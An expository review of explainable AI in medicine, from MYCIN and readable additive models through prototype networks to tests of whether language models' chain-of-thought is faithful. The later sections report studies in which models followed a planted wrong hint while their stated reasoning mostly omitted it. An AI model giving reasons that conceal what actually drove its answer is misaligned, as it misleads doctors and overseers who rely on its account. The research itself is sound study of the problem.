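LIME, Shapley values and heat maps all explain a decision after it has been made. Researchers wrote diagnostic programs with built-in explanations decades before neural networks could read X-rays.

### MYCIN and its rules

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that helped doctors identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose a drug. It used several hundred if-then rules from medical experts. Under one rule, a round organism that tested negative on the Gram stain, a laboratory dye test, was probably *Neisseria*. This conclusion had a strength of 0.8 out of 1.

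MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could do so and checked their conditions. If a condition was still unknown, the program looked for other rules that would settle it, or asked the doctor. It recorded every step and drew its explanations from this record.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation. The program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established, such as that the organism is rod-shaped, and then prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the organism probably belongs to a family of gut bacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, the program moves one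 step up the chain of rules and prints the one that uses the category to identify the organism. Typing HOW moves down the chain. When the doctor asks how the program established the result of the Gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

These explanations are faithful because the rule on the screen is an English translation of the rule the program applied. But users could only use WHY to ask which rule needed a particular answer.

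Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes how much MYCIN's rules left out, which became clear when he tried to use them to teach medical students. One rule bars the program from prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule doesn't mention this, so a student who asked for the reason could only get the rule again. A doctor who knows the reason can judge when to break the rule, for instance if no other drug would save the child.

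Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first, so a student could learn nothing about medicine from that order.

Clancey wrote a program to supply some of the missing reasons for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules about bacterial meningitis. It linked each rule to a step in the course of an infection, in which bacteria enter the body, travel to the site, multiply and cause symptoms. One rule, for example, links alcoholism to a bacterium that lives in the throat. The program's explanation is that alcoholics may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, carrying the bacteria to the lungs, and that their defences are weak.

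Doctors often did no better than MYCIN at justifying their rules. When the researchers asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, many could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally took. Clancey concluded that experts rarely reason through the causes in ordinary cases, but do so when a symptom is odd or to check a diagnosis they have already made. A rule without its justification may therefore describe an expert's thinking quite well and still fail to explain the disease. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) described the justifications as rationales added after the fact, which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

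### A readable model of pneumonia deaths

Experts supplied MYCIN's rules, so the rules contained few surprises for them. A model that learns from patients' records can pick up patterns that nobody intended, and people can find those patterns if the model is readable.

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit patients at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, meaning that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor 86% of the time. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the patient's features into a probability, had an AUC of 0.77.

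Another, less accurate model consisted of readable rules, one of which linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used this rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew of ways to fix it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they chose logistic regression instead because they could not tell what else in the networks needed fixing.

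Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained an additive model:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death and $b$ is a constant. Each curve $f_j$ gives the points a feature adds or subtracts at each of its values. These curves can take any shape, whereas logistic regression allows only straight lines. The last sum covers a few pairs of features that matter in combination, and a reader can view each pair as a coloured grid.

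Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so a patient with zero points on every curve has roughly the average risk, which is a probability of 0.1 when $b$ is about −2.2. In the pneumonia model, an age of 86 adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the temperature adds exactly 1 and everything else adds zero, the total is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, and the probability is $1/(1+e^{0.85}) \approx 0.30$. A list of these points describes the model's calculation completely, whereas a LIME explanation only approximates the calculation of the model it is applied to.

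The model had 56 curves and grids, few enough to read through. Asthma lowered the predicted risk, as in the old pattern. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, possibly because these patients get treatment earlier and more aggressively. The rule-based model of the 1990s had not revealed the patterns for lung disease or chest pain. According to the abstract of a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably also learned the chest pain pattern without anyone knowing.

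The heart-rate curve revealed a different fault. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which covers all normal rates. When Caruana and colleagues checked the data, they found no recorded rates in that range. For 91% of patients the record contained a zero, which meant the rate was either normal or not measured. A hospital that entered a normal rate of 70 would have received a prediction based on a part of the curve where the model had no data.

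An expert can repair the model by setting the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other curves. Retraining the model without the asthma column might work less well, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from a related feature, such as wheezing. Setting the curve to zero only makes the model ignore asthma. To redraw it, the expert has to supply the added risk, because the data cannot show how much more dangerous pneumonia is for asthma patients who stay at home.

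Whether the asthma curve needs editing depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited model correct for a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. The same model is dangerous when it is used to help decide that care. In both cases the curves accurately describe the model, but they show correlations, not causes. Someone still had to know how hospitals treat asthma to see the danger, just as DeGrave and colleagues had to know where the X-rays came from.

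Such a pattern would be easier to find in a network today than in the 1990s. An auditor could add or remove asthma in every patient's record and compare the outputs, or look at SHAP values. With the additive model, though, an auditor can read every curve without first suspecting a problem, and an expert can change one curve without affecting the others. A network is harder to edit this way because each weight contributes to many patterns at once.

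The first advantage shrinks as models grow. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features. Their model had more than 4,000 terms, too many to read, so they showed the six that raised each patient's risk most. For one patient with a 93% predicted probability of return, the top four terms were counts of earlier hospital stays.

### Diagnosis by way of named findings

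An additive model needs inputs that mean something by themselves, and the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself. Concept bottleneck networks get around this by using two parts. The first is an ordinary image network that scores concepts, which are findings a doctor could name. The second is usually much simpler and computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 and tested it on X-rays of arthritic knees, using findings such as bone spurs. Training is expensive because experts must label the images with each finding as well as the diagnosis.

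Suppose the first part of a network scores two findings on a chest X-ray between 0 and 1, a cloudy patch in the lung and fluid around it, and the second part computes

$$z = -2.5 + 4\cdot\text{patch} + 1\cdot\text{fluid}$$

If the patch scores 0.9 and the fluid 0.2, $z$ is 1.3, which the sigmoid function converts to a pneumonia probability of 0.79. The explanation is that the network found a cloudy patch, which contributed 3.6 points, and perhaps a little fluid.

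A doctor who looks at the film may decide that the patch is only a fold of skin. The doctor can change its score to 0, and the second part then recalculates $z$ as −2.3 and the probability as 0.09. With a heat map, the doctor could see that the network had relied on the wrong area but could not enter a correction.

The correction works as intended only if the patch score reflects nothing but the patch. When the score also contains other information, researchers call this concept leakage. Suppose two patients have equally cloudy patches and no fluid. The network scores one patch 0.95 because the film has the marker of a hospital where most patients have pneumonia, and it scores the other 0.65. The probabilities of pneumonia are then 0.79 and 0.52. Both explanations mention only the patch, although the marker caused the difference. Checking whether the network recognises patches would not expose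 the problem, because both scores are above 0.5 and count as correct. If the doctor confirms both patches by entering 1, both probabilities become 0.82.

Training encourages leakage when the named findings are not enough to make the diagnosis. If both parts are trained together, the first part can learn to adjust a finding's score to carry other information that improves the diagnosis. Training the first part only to score the findings removes this pressure, but its scores may still vary with the hospital or the scanner, and the second part can learn to use that variation. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the example, but it would also discard uncertainty about faint patches and might make the diagnoses less accurate.

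Even without leakage, the explanation starts only at the findings. If a doctor asks why the network scored the patch 0.9, the score came from an ordinary image network, which is as hard to explain as any other. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical imaging, mentions one design that also learns a typical example of each concept and uses it to show where in the image the concept appears.

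### Diagnosis by resemblance

An explanation can also use examples instead of named findings. A prototype network compares parts of a new image with prototypes, which represent typical parts of training images. It explains its decision by showing the matches side by side, such as a patch of the X-ray next to a similar patch from an earlier patient with pneumonia. This is similar to how doctors recognise a disease at once.

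The network first divides the image into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length. In ProtoPNet, the 2019 design on which many medical versions build, the similarity between the two is

$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

where $d^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between the lists, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a pneumonia prototype is (3, 1). A patch with the list (3.3, 0.9) has $d^2$ = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1 and a similarity of about 2.4. For a patch with (6, 2), $d^2$ is 10 and the similarity only about 0.1. The network keeps the best match for each prototype, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each disease. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the list of the nearest real patch, so that there is a picture to show.

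The arithmetic is as easy to follow as in the additive model, but the numbers in the lists are activations, which have no names. Two patches may have similar lists because they came from the same kind of scanner. A doctor who sees two cloudy patches side by side will naturally assume the network matched them because they are cloudy, and nothing in the pictures would correct this. Le and colleagues say the method assumes that patches with similar lists are biologically similar, which training does not guarantee.

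The frame around a patch can also mislead the doctor. In a deep network, the numbers for a patch depend partly on pixels well outside it, so the match may be based on something outside the frame. One remedy is to use an image network whose final numbers for each patch depend only on a small area of the image.

Prototypes can also represent shortcuts, including lettering on X-rays and coloured patches in photographs of skin. The design lets people look through the prototypes and switch off the bad ones by setting their weights to zero, as Nauta and colleagues did with X-rays of bones and pictures of skin. For mammograms, Barnett and colleagues instead used experts' outlines during training to penalise prototypes that responded to healthy tissue. Both remedies take up experts' time.

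Le and colleagues found 486 studies of prototypes in medical imaging and examined 101 closely. Many used prototypes for purposes other than explanation, such as learning from few labelled images, and 26 showed users matching regions or cases. Only four of those 26 tested whether the explanations were faithful. Most of the others showed a few selected images or checked whether the highlighted areas overlapped with experts' marks.

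A proper test has to show both that hiding the highlighted region weakens the match with the prototype and that removing the prototype changes the diagnosis. None of the four studies tested both. One tested the match, by replacing the pixels that its heat map had marked as unimportant. The other three tested the effect on the diagnosis, for example by keeping only the patches most similar to the prototypes. Some networks also combine the prototypes with an ordinary classifier, so the prototypes explain only part of the output.

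The survey selected its classification studies for new designs, so the proportion among routine applications might differ. But built-in explanations clearly do not get the testing they need, perhaps because people assume that an explanation inside the model must be right. (Only one of the studies measured whether its explanations helped clinicians.)

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

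The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop ProtoPNet, made the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the model, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. A doctor using an explanation that is right for 90% of patients cannot tell which patients are in the 10% for whom it is wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about explanations of large networks.

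*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors by applying post-hoc methods to an additive model, where the true importance of each feature was known. It compared the methods' rankings of the features with the true ranking. The rank correlation was 0.87 for a version of SHAP after 500 samples. For LIME it never rose much above 0.63, and LIME's ten most important features included only about six of the true ten. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of importance, but a user who wanted to know what drove this model would have done better to read the model itself.

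Rudin's argument is weaker against explanations that answer a narrow question. For example, a statement that the diagnosis would have been the same without the fever can be completely correct even though it leaves out almost everything about the model. Defenders of post-hoc explanations add that imperfect ones may still help doctors, which experiments can test.

Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. When the inputs are meaningful features, many models often predict almost equally well, and she expects some of them to be simple. In her main example, from criminal justice, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system with a secret formula. Readable models may even end up more accurate, because their developers can spot mistakes in the data, as Caruana and colleagues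 did with heart rates.

A less accurate model harms patients however clear its explanations are. *Beyond Explainability* (Hackstadt, 2026), an essay on medical ethics, reports that some people would prefer a thoroughly tested black box to a readable model with less testing. Hackstadt wants regulators to require testing first and readable models second. If the black box is more accurate, hospitals should have access to both.

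For medical records, the evidence mostly supports Rudin. The table compares the AUCs of additive models with those of logistic regression, neural networks and boosting, which adds together many small models. The first two rows come from Caruana and colleagues and the third from Bin Tareaf and colleagues.

| Prediction | Logistic regression | Additive model | Best boosting model | Neural network |
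|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.8432 | 0.8576 | 0.8493 | Not tested |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.7523 | 0.7833 | 0.7835 | Not tested |
| Past heart attack | 0.8405 | 0.8430 | 0.8439 | 0.8432 |

Caruana and colleagues did not train a neural network for their comparison, but they mention that the networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data. That would put those networks roughly level with the additive model.

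The heart-attack comparison is larger and more recent. It used answers from 442,067 people in an American health survey and included TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables of data. TabICL scored 0.8440, only 0.001 more than the additive model, and took about 19 minutes to process 88,413 people, while the additive model took a tenth of a second. The choice of inputs affected the scores far more than the choice of model. When the researchers removed the answers about angina diagnoses and chest scans, which tend to follow from heart disease, every model's score fell by about 0.05.

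But even logistic regression came within 0.004 of the best model, so the survey answers probably contained few complicated patterns for a network to find. The models also identified people who already knew they had had a heart attack, rather than predicting who would have one.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues then edited the additive model. With one threshold for everyone, the unedited model detected 89% of past heart attacks in men but only 75% in women. Deleting the terms that involved sex narrowed the gap from about 13 percentage points to 4 but did not close it, because other answers also carry information about sex. Adding a separate adjustment for men and women reduced it to 1 point. Using a different threshold for each sex worked equally well and is possible with any model, so the benefit of editing was that people could see and record what had changed.

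Readable models do less well in a more general comparison. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on many kinds of tabular data using Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. With tuning, the same type of additive model scored 1292, while the best neural network scored 1569 and a boosting method 1532. On the usual Elo scale, the network would beat the additive model on about 83% of datasets. Elo scores don't measure the size of each win, so many of these wins may be too small to matter to a patient. A readable model may still do worse on a new problem, which a hospital can check by training both kinds on its own data and comparing them.

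Images are harder because every readable design for them still has an ordinary network underneath. Le and colleagues note that several prototype networks reportedly perform as well as black boxes, though their design and training are more complicated. These comparisons are hard to interpret because new models often differ from older ones in data and pretraining as well as prototypes. Le and colleagues recommend testing each network against an otherwise identical one without the prototype layer. They also found that none of the 27 studies on outlining organs and tumours showed users the matching parts or cases.

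Text causes a different problem for additive models, because a word's meaning depends on its context. A model could assign points to each word in a doctor's letter, but "pneumonia" should count differently in "no sign of pneumonia". Scoring pairs of words helps with short phrases but not with an argument that runs over several sentences. Large general models write reports and answer open questions, so no fixed list of findings could cover everything they do. Rudin's advice to prefer an equally accurate readable model applies only where one exists, and nobody has yet built one for these tasks. A hospital could have a language model extract findings from a letter and pass them to an additive model. The final step would then be readable, but the hospital would still need another way to check why the language model reported a finding.

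## Reasons the network writes in words

A language model can give a reason for its diagnosis in ordinary sentences, as a doctor does. Before such models were good enough to do this, researchers tried to make image classifiers do the same by training networks to imitate radiologists' wording.

### Captions trained on radiologists' wording

In *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence*, Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2018) started with a finished classifier that detected hip fractures on X-rays about as well as a radiologist. They kept its weights fixed and trained a second network to turn the classifier's final activations into a sentence. Real radiology reports varied too much in wording for the network to imitate them well, so a radiologist labelled all 4,010 fractures with a few descriptive terms, and a program put the terms into a template. The second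 network learned to describe fractures with a vocabulary of 26 words, reporting, for example, a mildly displaced fracture of the neck of the femur.

The same radiologist checked the sentences for 200 fractures. They described the type of fracture appropriately in 98% of cases, compared with 78% for the original reports, which often left the description out. They were worse at giving the location (90% against 99%). Five doctors then rated different explanations of a fracture diagnosis from 1 to 10. Heat maps averaged 4.4, sentences 7.0, and the two together 8.8.

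These results show that the sentences were accurate about the patient and that doctors liked them. They do not show why the classifier reported a fracture, and the training could not have taught the second network to explain that. For each X-ray, training reduced the penalty

$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(w_t)$$

where $L$ is the number of words in the template sentence and $p(w_t)$ is the probability the second network gave to the correct word at position $t$. The classifier's reasons appear nowhere in this formula. Suppose one classifier detects fractures from the broken edge of the bone, and another from a marker that the emergency department puts on its films. The correct sentence for a given X-ray is the same in both cases, so training rewards a description of the broken bone even when the classifier relied on the marker.

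The second network receives only the classifier's activations, so if it can describe how far the bone has shifted, the activations must contain information about the shift. But the classifier may not have used that information to detect the fracture. Gale and colleagues accept that doctors' descriptions are often post-hoc too, and argue that doctors expect such explanations and find them satisfactory.

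In *Justifying Diagnosis Decisions by Deep Neural Networks*, Spinks and Moens (2019) built a network that wrote a diagnosis and a caption as one text. It converted a chest X-ray into a list of numbers, then decoded the list into words. The first word was the diagnosis, either "normal" or "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart), and the rest was a caption such as "heart size slightly elevated". Each word depended on the words before it, so the diagnosis could influence the caption but not the reverse. The researchers scored the captions mainly by how many words and phrases they shared with radiologists' text, which again rewards plausible wording.

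The network also drew an X-ray for the other diagnosis. A program adjusted the list of numbers until it decoded to that diagnosis, while keeping the picture as similar as possible to the patient's. The resulting picture is a counterfactual explanation. It is more closely connected to the diagnosis than the caption is, because the search uses the same decoder that produced the diagnosis. Three clinicians rated how well the evidence explained each diagnosis on a scale from 1 to 4. The caption and picture together averaged 2.39, and heat maps from another network averaged 1.31. The clinicians agreed with the diagnoses about equally often in both cases (88% and 89%).

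### Reasoning before the answer

In a chain of thought, a language model writes out its reasons in steps before it gives an answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. If the model has written that fluid in the lungs suggests heart failure, it computes its answer from a text that includes that sentence. The written steps can therefore affect the answer, whereas Spinks and Moens's captions could not.

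The model's answer doesn't have to depend on the steps it writes. The patient's details are still in the input, so the model may compute the answer directly from them and write steps that suit it. Researchers can't tell whether this happened just by reading the steps, so they run tests. They remove a step, or a fact it relies on, and check whether the answer changes. They can also change a cited fact, such as turning a fever into a normal temperature, and check whether the answer changes as the stated reasoning implies. Or they add a hint that favours one answer. If the hint changes the answer and the chain of thought doesn't mention it, the stated reasons have left out a cause.

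The hint test goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). The test resembles Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with stockings, in which shoppers' choices depended on position but nobody gave position as a reason.

All these tests require a written chain of thought, and models may write less of it if they become able to solve harder problems without it.

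### Masked evidence and planted hints

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, applied such tests to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In the first experiment, each model gave up to five steps of reasoning and supported each step with a few words copied exactly from the question. The researchers then masked one of these quotations in the question, ran the model again, and counted the step as causal if the answer changed.

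In another experiment, the researchers added a line to the question saying that a wrong option was correct. A program then searched the models' reasoning for phrases that acknowledged this hint.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps whose removal changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Correct answers without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Correct answers with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
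| Answers that followed the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Answers that acknowledged the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

The hint results are the more convincing evidence of unfaithful reasoning. Between 72% and 82% of the answers switched to the wrong option when the hint was included, so the hint must have caused nearly all of these changes. Yet ChatGPT and Gemini justified their answers as if the medical facts had led to them. The program may have missed some subtle acknowledgements of the hint, but it agreed with human judgement in the examples the researchers checked. Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint, so acknowledging it did not make Claude more cautious.

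The models should mention the hint in their explanations, even though following it may be reasonable because the user may well know the answer. Hospital records contain many similar hints, such as a suspected diagnosis on an X-ray request. A doctor reading a model's reasoning needs to know whether the model found independent evidence or repeated the suspicion.

A subtler cue had almost no effect. When three worked examples all had B as the correct answer, the models wrongly chose B on only 1% or 2% of the test questions. None of them mentioned the pattern, but it hardly affected their answers, so there was little influence to report. Turpin and colleagues had found earlier models susceptible to such patterns.

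### A reason can matter without being necessary

The figures for removed steps are harder to interpret. One question describes a baby boy with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair, and large bubbles containing microbes in his white blood cells. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder of the immune system. A model's first step cited the phrase "recurrent bacterial infections", and the researchers masked it. But the next sentence of the question still described several hospital stays for bacterial infections, so the model could have relied heavily on the infections and still given the same answer after the masking.

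Different findings can also support the same conclusion. Suppose a model diagnoses the syndrome whenever it detects either silver hair or the bubbles in the cells, and it cites both in a patient who has both. Masking either one leaves the other, so the answer does not change and the test counts neither step as causal, even though the answer depends entirely on these two findings. Masking both would reveal this. In the earlier invented pneumonia model, which required both a cough and low oxygen, removing either one would have changed the diagnosis. The score therefore depends on how the evidence combines as well as on whether the explanation is faithful.

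A careful doctor could fail this test too. A doctor who cited fluid in the lungs, crackles and a fast heartbeat when diagnosing the 74-year-old woman with heart failure would probably have made the same diagnosis without the crackles. We would not conclude from this that the crackles had played no part. Afolabi and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the influence of the steps, because they removed only one at a time.

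The experiment also altered the question, so it shows whether the model needed a quoted fact. Testing the written step would mean editing the chain of thought and having the model continue from the edited version.

Afolabi and colleagues' second argument for unfaithfulness is that masking a quotation was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. For ChatGPT the figures were 31% and 5%, but for the other two models the difference could have been due to chance. They argue that if the answers had depended on the cited facts, removing those facts should mostly have made the answers worse. But ChatGPT had answered only about eight questions wrongly at first. Models are also probably least certain about the questions they get wrong, so any disturbance can change those answers and happen to correct some of them. The researchers call the result likely evidence of unfaithfulness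 but not proof, partly because the mask itself might confuse the models.

### What physicians and lay people thought

Afolabi and colleagues also had the three models answer 30 medical questions posted on Reddit. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one.

| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
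| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The lay participants found the models similarly trustworthy, although the physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness. Lay people found the answers from the model that physicians rated least accurate the easiest to understand. Physicians also gave all three models nearly the same score for logical consistency, so an answer could be consistent and still be medically weaker.

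The physicians' ratings measure whether the answers were medically sound. They cannot measure faithfulness, although the paper presents them that way, because the physicians saw only the finished text, and a text can be accurate, complete and logical whatever caused the model to write it. The lay ratings come closer to measuring plausibility.

### Deleting the findings a model cites

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on 150 questions of the same kind with six other models. Each model answered a question and named five clinical concepts that had mattered. The researchers deleted each concept from the question in turn and calculated

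$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of concepts whose deletion changed the answer}}{\text{number of concepts cited}}$$

Overall, 23.3% of the concepts changed the answer. The figure was 19.2% for symptoms, 21.2% for concepts about the disease process, 26.1% for diagnostic findings, 31.1% for treatments and 31.8% for anatomy. Bolla and colleagues conclude that doctors should be particularly wary of explanations based on symptoms. The figures for symptoms and anatomy come from only 156 and 170 concepts, but the gap between them is unlikely to be pure chance.

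If deleting a symptom changes the network's answer less than deleting an anatomical abnormality does, there may still be an innocent explanation. Several symptoms often point to the same disease, so the others would still support the answer after one is deleted. A question may mention only one abnormality, and deleting it would remove evidence that nothing else in the question provides.

The paper's own example raises further doubts about what the test measured. GPT-4o-mini had to choose which finding a doctor would expect in a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. It chose a low level of parathyroid hormone. Deleting the heart defect changed its answer, which is reasonable evidence that the defect mattered. But the test also counted DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism as causal. These are the model's conclusions. The printed case lists neither among the baby's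 findings and mentions low parathyroid hormone only in the answer options. It is unclear what the researchers deleted to test these two, but the result could not show that the model had relied on a fact about the baby.

Answers can also change without a deletion. Bolla and colleagues separately asked each model every question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words. The table compares how often the answers varied across these runs with how often a deletion changed the answer.

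| Model | Repeated runs that gave a different answer | Deletions that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 28% |

The last column averages 25%, slightly more than the paper's overall figure. If the deletion test used the same random settings, chance could account for nearly all of OpenBioLLM's score and very little of MedGemma's. Such tests should routinely include a comparison with repeated runs, as tests of heat maps do with random patches.

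Random variation might also explain the finding in the paper's title. The score was 0.21 for correct answers and 0.40 for wrong ones, and it was lower for models and questions with more consistent answers. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. That may be true, but an easy question tends to contain several clues to the same answer, so deleting one doesn't change the answer. On a hard question, the model may be close to switching answers anyway. Both effects would produce the same pattern without any shortcut.

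The researchers also report that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time while sharing only 9% of the concepts they cited. Much of this disagreement over concepts may come from unstable lists or wording rather than different reasons for the answers, since a single model, asked the same question again, shared only 3% to 13% of its concepts with its earlier reply.

The two studies show that a model's answer usually stays the same when any one fact the model cites is removed, and the hint experiment shows that a model can leave out the main cause of its answer. Neither study supports the claim that nine-tenths or three-quarters of a model's stated reasons are false. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed ways of assessing medical reasoning in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* and found faithfulness the least well covered. They found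 only one clinical study that tested faithfulness by removing evidence, and that study used multiple-choice questions. Real patient records are much longer and repeat the same facts in many places, so removing one mention at a time would be even less informative there.

### Asking a model for its weights

A fairer way to compare models with doctors would be to ask the models how much each piece of information mattered to their decisions, as researchers ask doctors in judgement analysis. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability*.

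The researchers first gave the models new preferences with known true values. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. A decision-maker always chose the option with the higher weighted total.

Suppose Macbeth's weight is 60 for floor area and −40 for ceiling height. If flat A exceeds flat B by half a unit on both and is otherwise equal, its total is higher by 30 − 20 = 10, and Macbeth chooses it. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker but never showed the models the weights.

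They then had the models make new choices on behalf of the same characters and used regression to estimate the weights the models actually applied. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their earlier choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The stated and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

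Common sense cannot explain this result, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. When the researchers asked the same questions of the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

Further training improved the reports. The researchers showed the models correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The improvement extended to preferences nobody had trained into the models. For 100 new characters, whose choices the models made from general knowledge, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

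For the doctors in Harries's thesis, the comparable correlations ranged from about 0.5 to 0.7. The models started near the bottom of that range and finished slightly above the top. People choosing homes scored higher, at 0.80 and 0.86. The comparison is rough, since the models weighed only five attributes and the doctors had 12 or 13 cues, but it is enough to show that a model's account of itself can have some value.

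The same kind of system can report its weights fairly well yet not mention a hint that changed its answer. One possible reason, which Plunkett and colleagues point out, is that hint experiments test whether a model mentions an influence unprompted, while theirs asked about particular influences directly. The studies of homes and stockings suggested a similar difference in people. A doctor who thinks a model has copied the referring doctor's suspicion should ask about it specifically, though an untrained model's answer may still be wrong.

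### Training models to predict their own behaviour

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice questions with a hint attached. They asked it whether its answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. They then checked its replies by removing the hint and running the model again. Removing the hint changed the answer to about half of the questions, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Its full reply was correct in 8.9% of cases.

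The researchers then trained a copy of the model on correct replies, and its accuracy on new questions rose to 83.4%. To test whether this depended on the model predicting its own behaviour, they gave a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, the same training in predicting Qwen's behaviour. It reached only 58.1%. Llama is comparable to the observers in Morris's experiments, who also did worse than the people they were describing.

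The advantage also appeared when the researchers changed activations inside Qwen and asked both models to predict the effect on its output. The trained copy was exactly right 64% of the time, and Llama 54%. In a third task, models described what patterns of activations in a Llama model represented. A closely related model did as well as the Llama model itself, so the advantage may come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model.

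Gale's training rewards a caption for matching a radiologist's sentence, whereas this training rewards Qwen's reply for matching what happened when someone removed the hint. This training therefore rewards faithfulness, at least for this narrow question. Li and colleagues still warn that people must check such reports with more rigorous methods in high-stakes uses. For a question this precise, a hospital can often run the model again without the hint, as the researchers did.

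Training changes a model, so a copy trained to explain the original may no longer behave like it. The copy's explanations could then be accurate for the original but not for the copy itself. Surprisingly, *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found that the explanations tended to follow the copy's new behaviour.

For example, the original model might answer A with a hint and B without it, so the explanation in the training example is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. After training, the model might answer B in both cases. A model that had only learned the old explanations would still predict a change, but the trained model usually predicted no change. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time in the hint task. The figure was 82% in a task where moral judgements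 might depend on whether a story was in the first or third person, and 63% in a task where the user's stated role might affect whether the model refused a request.

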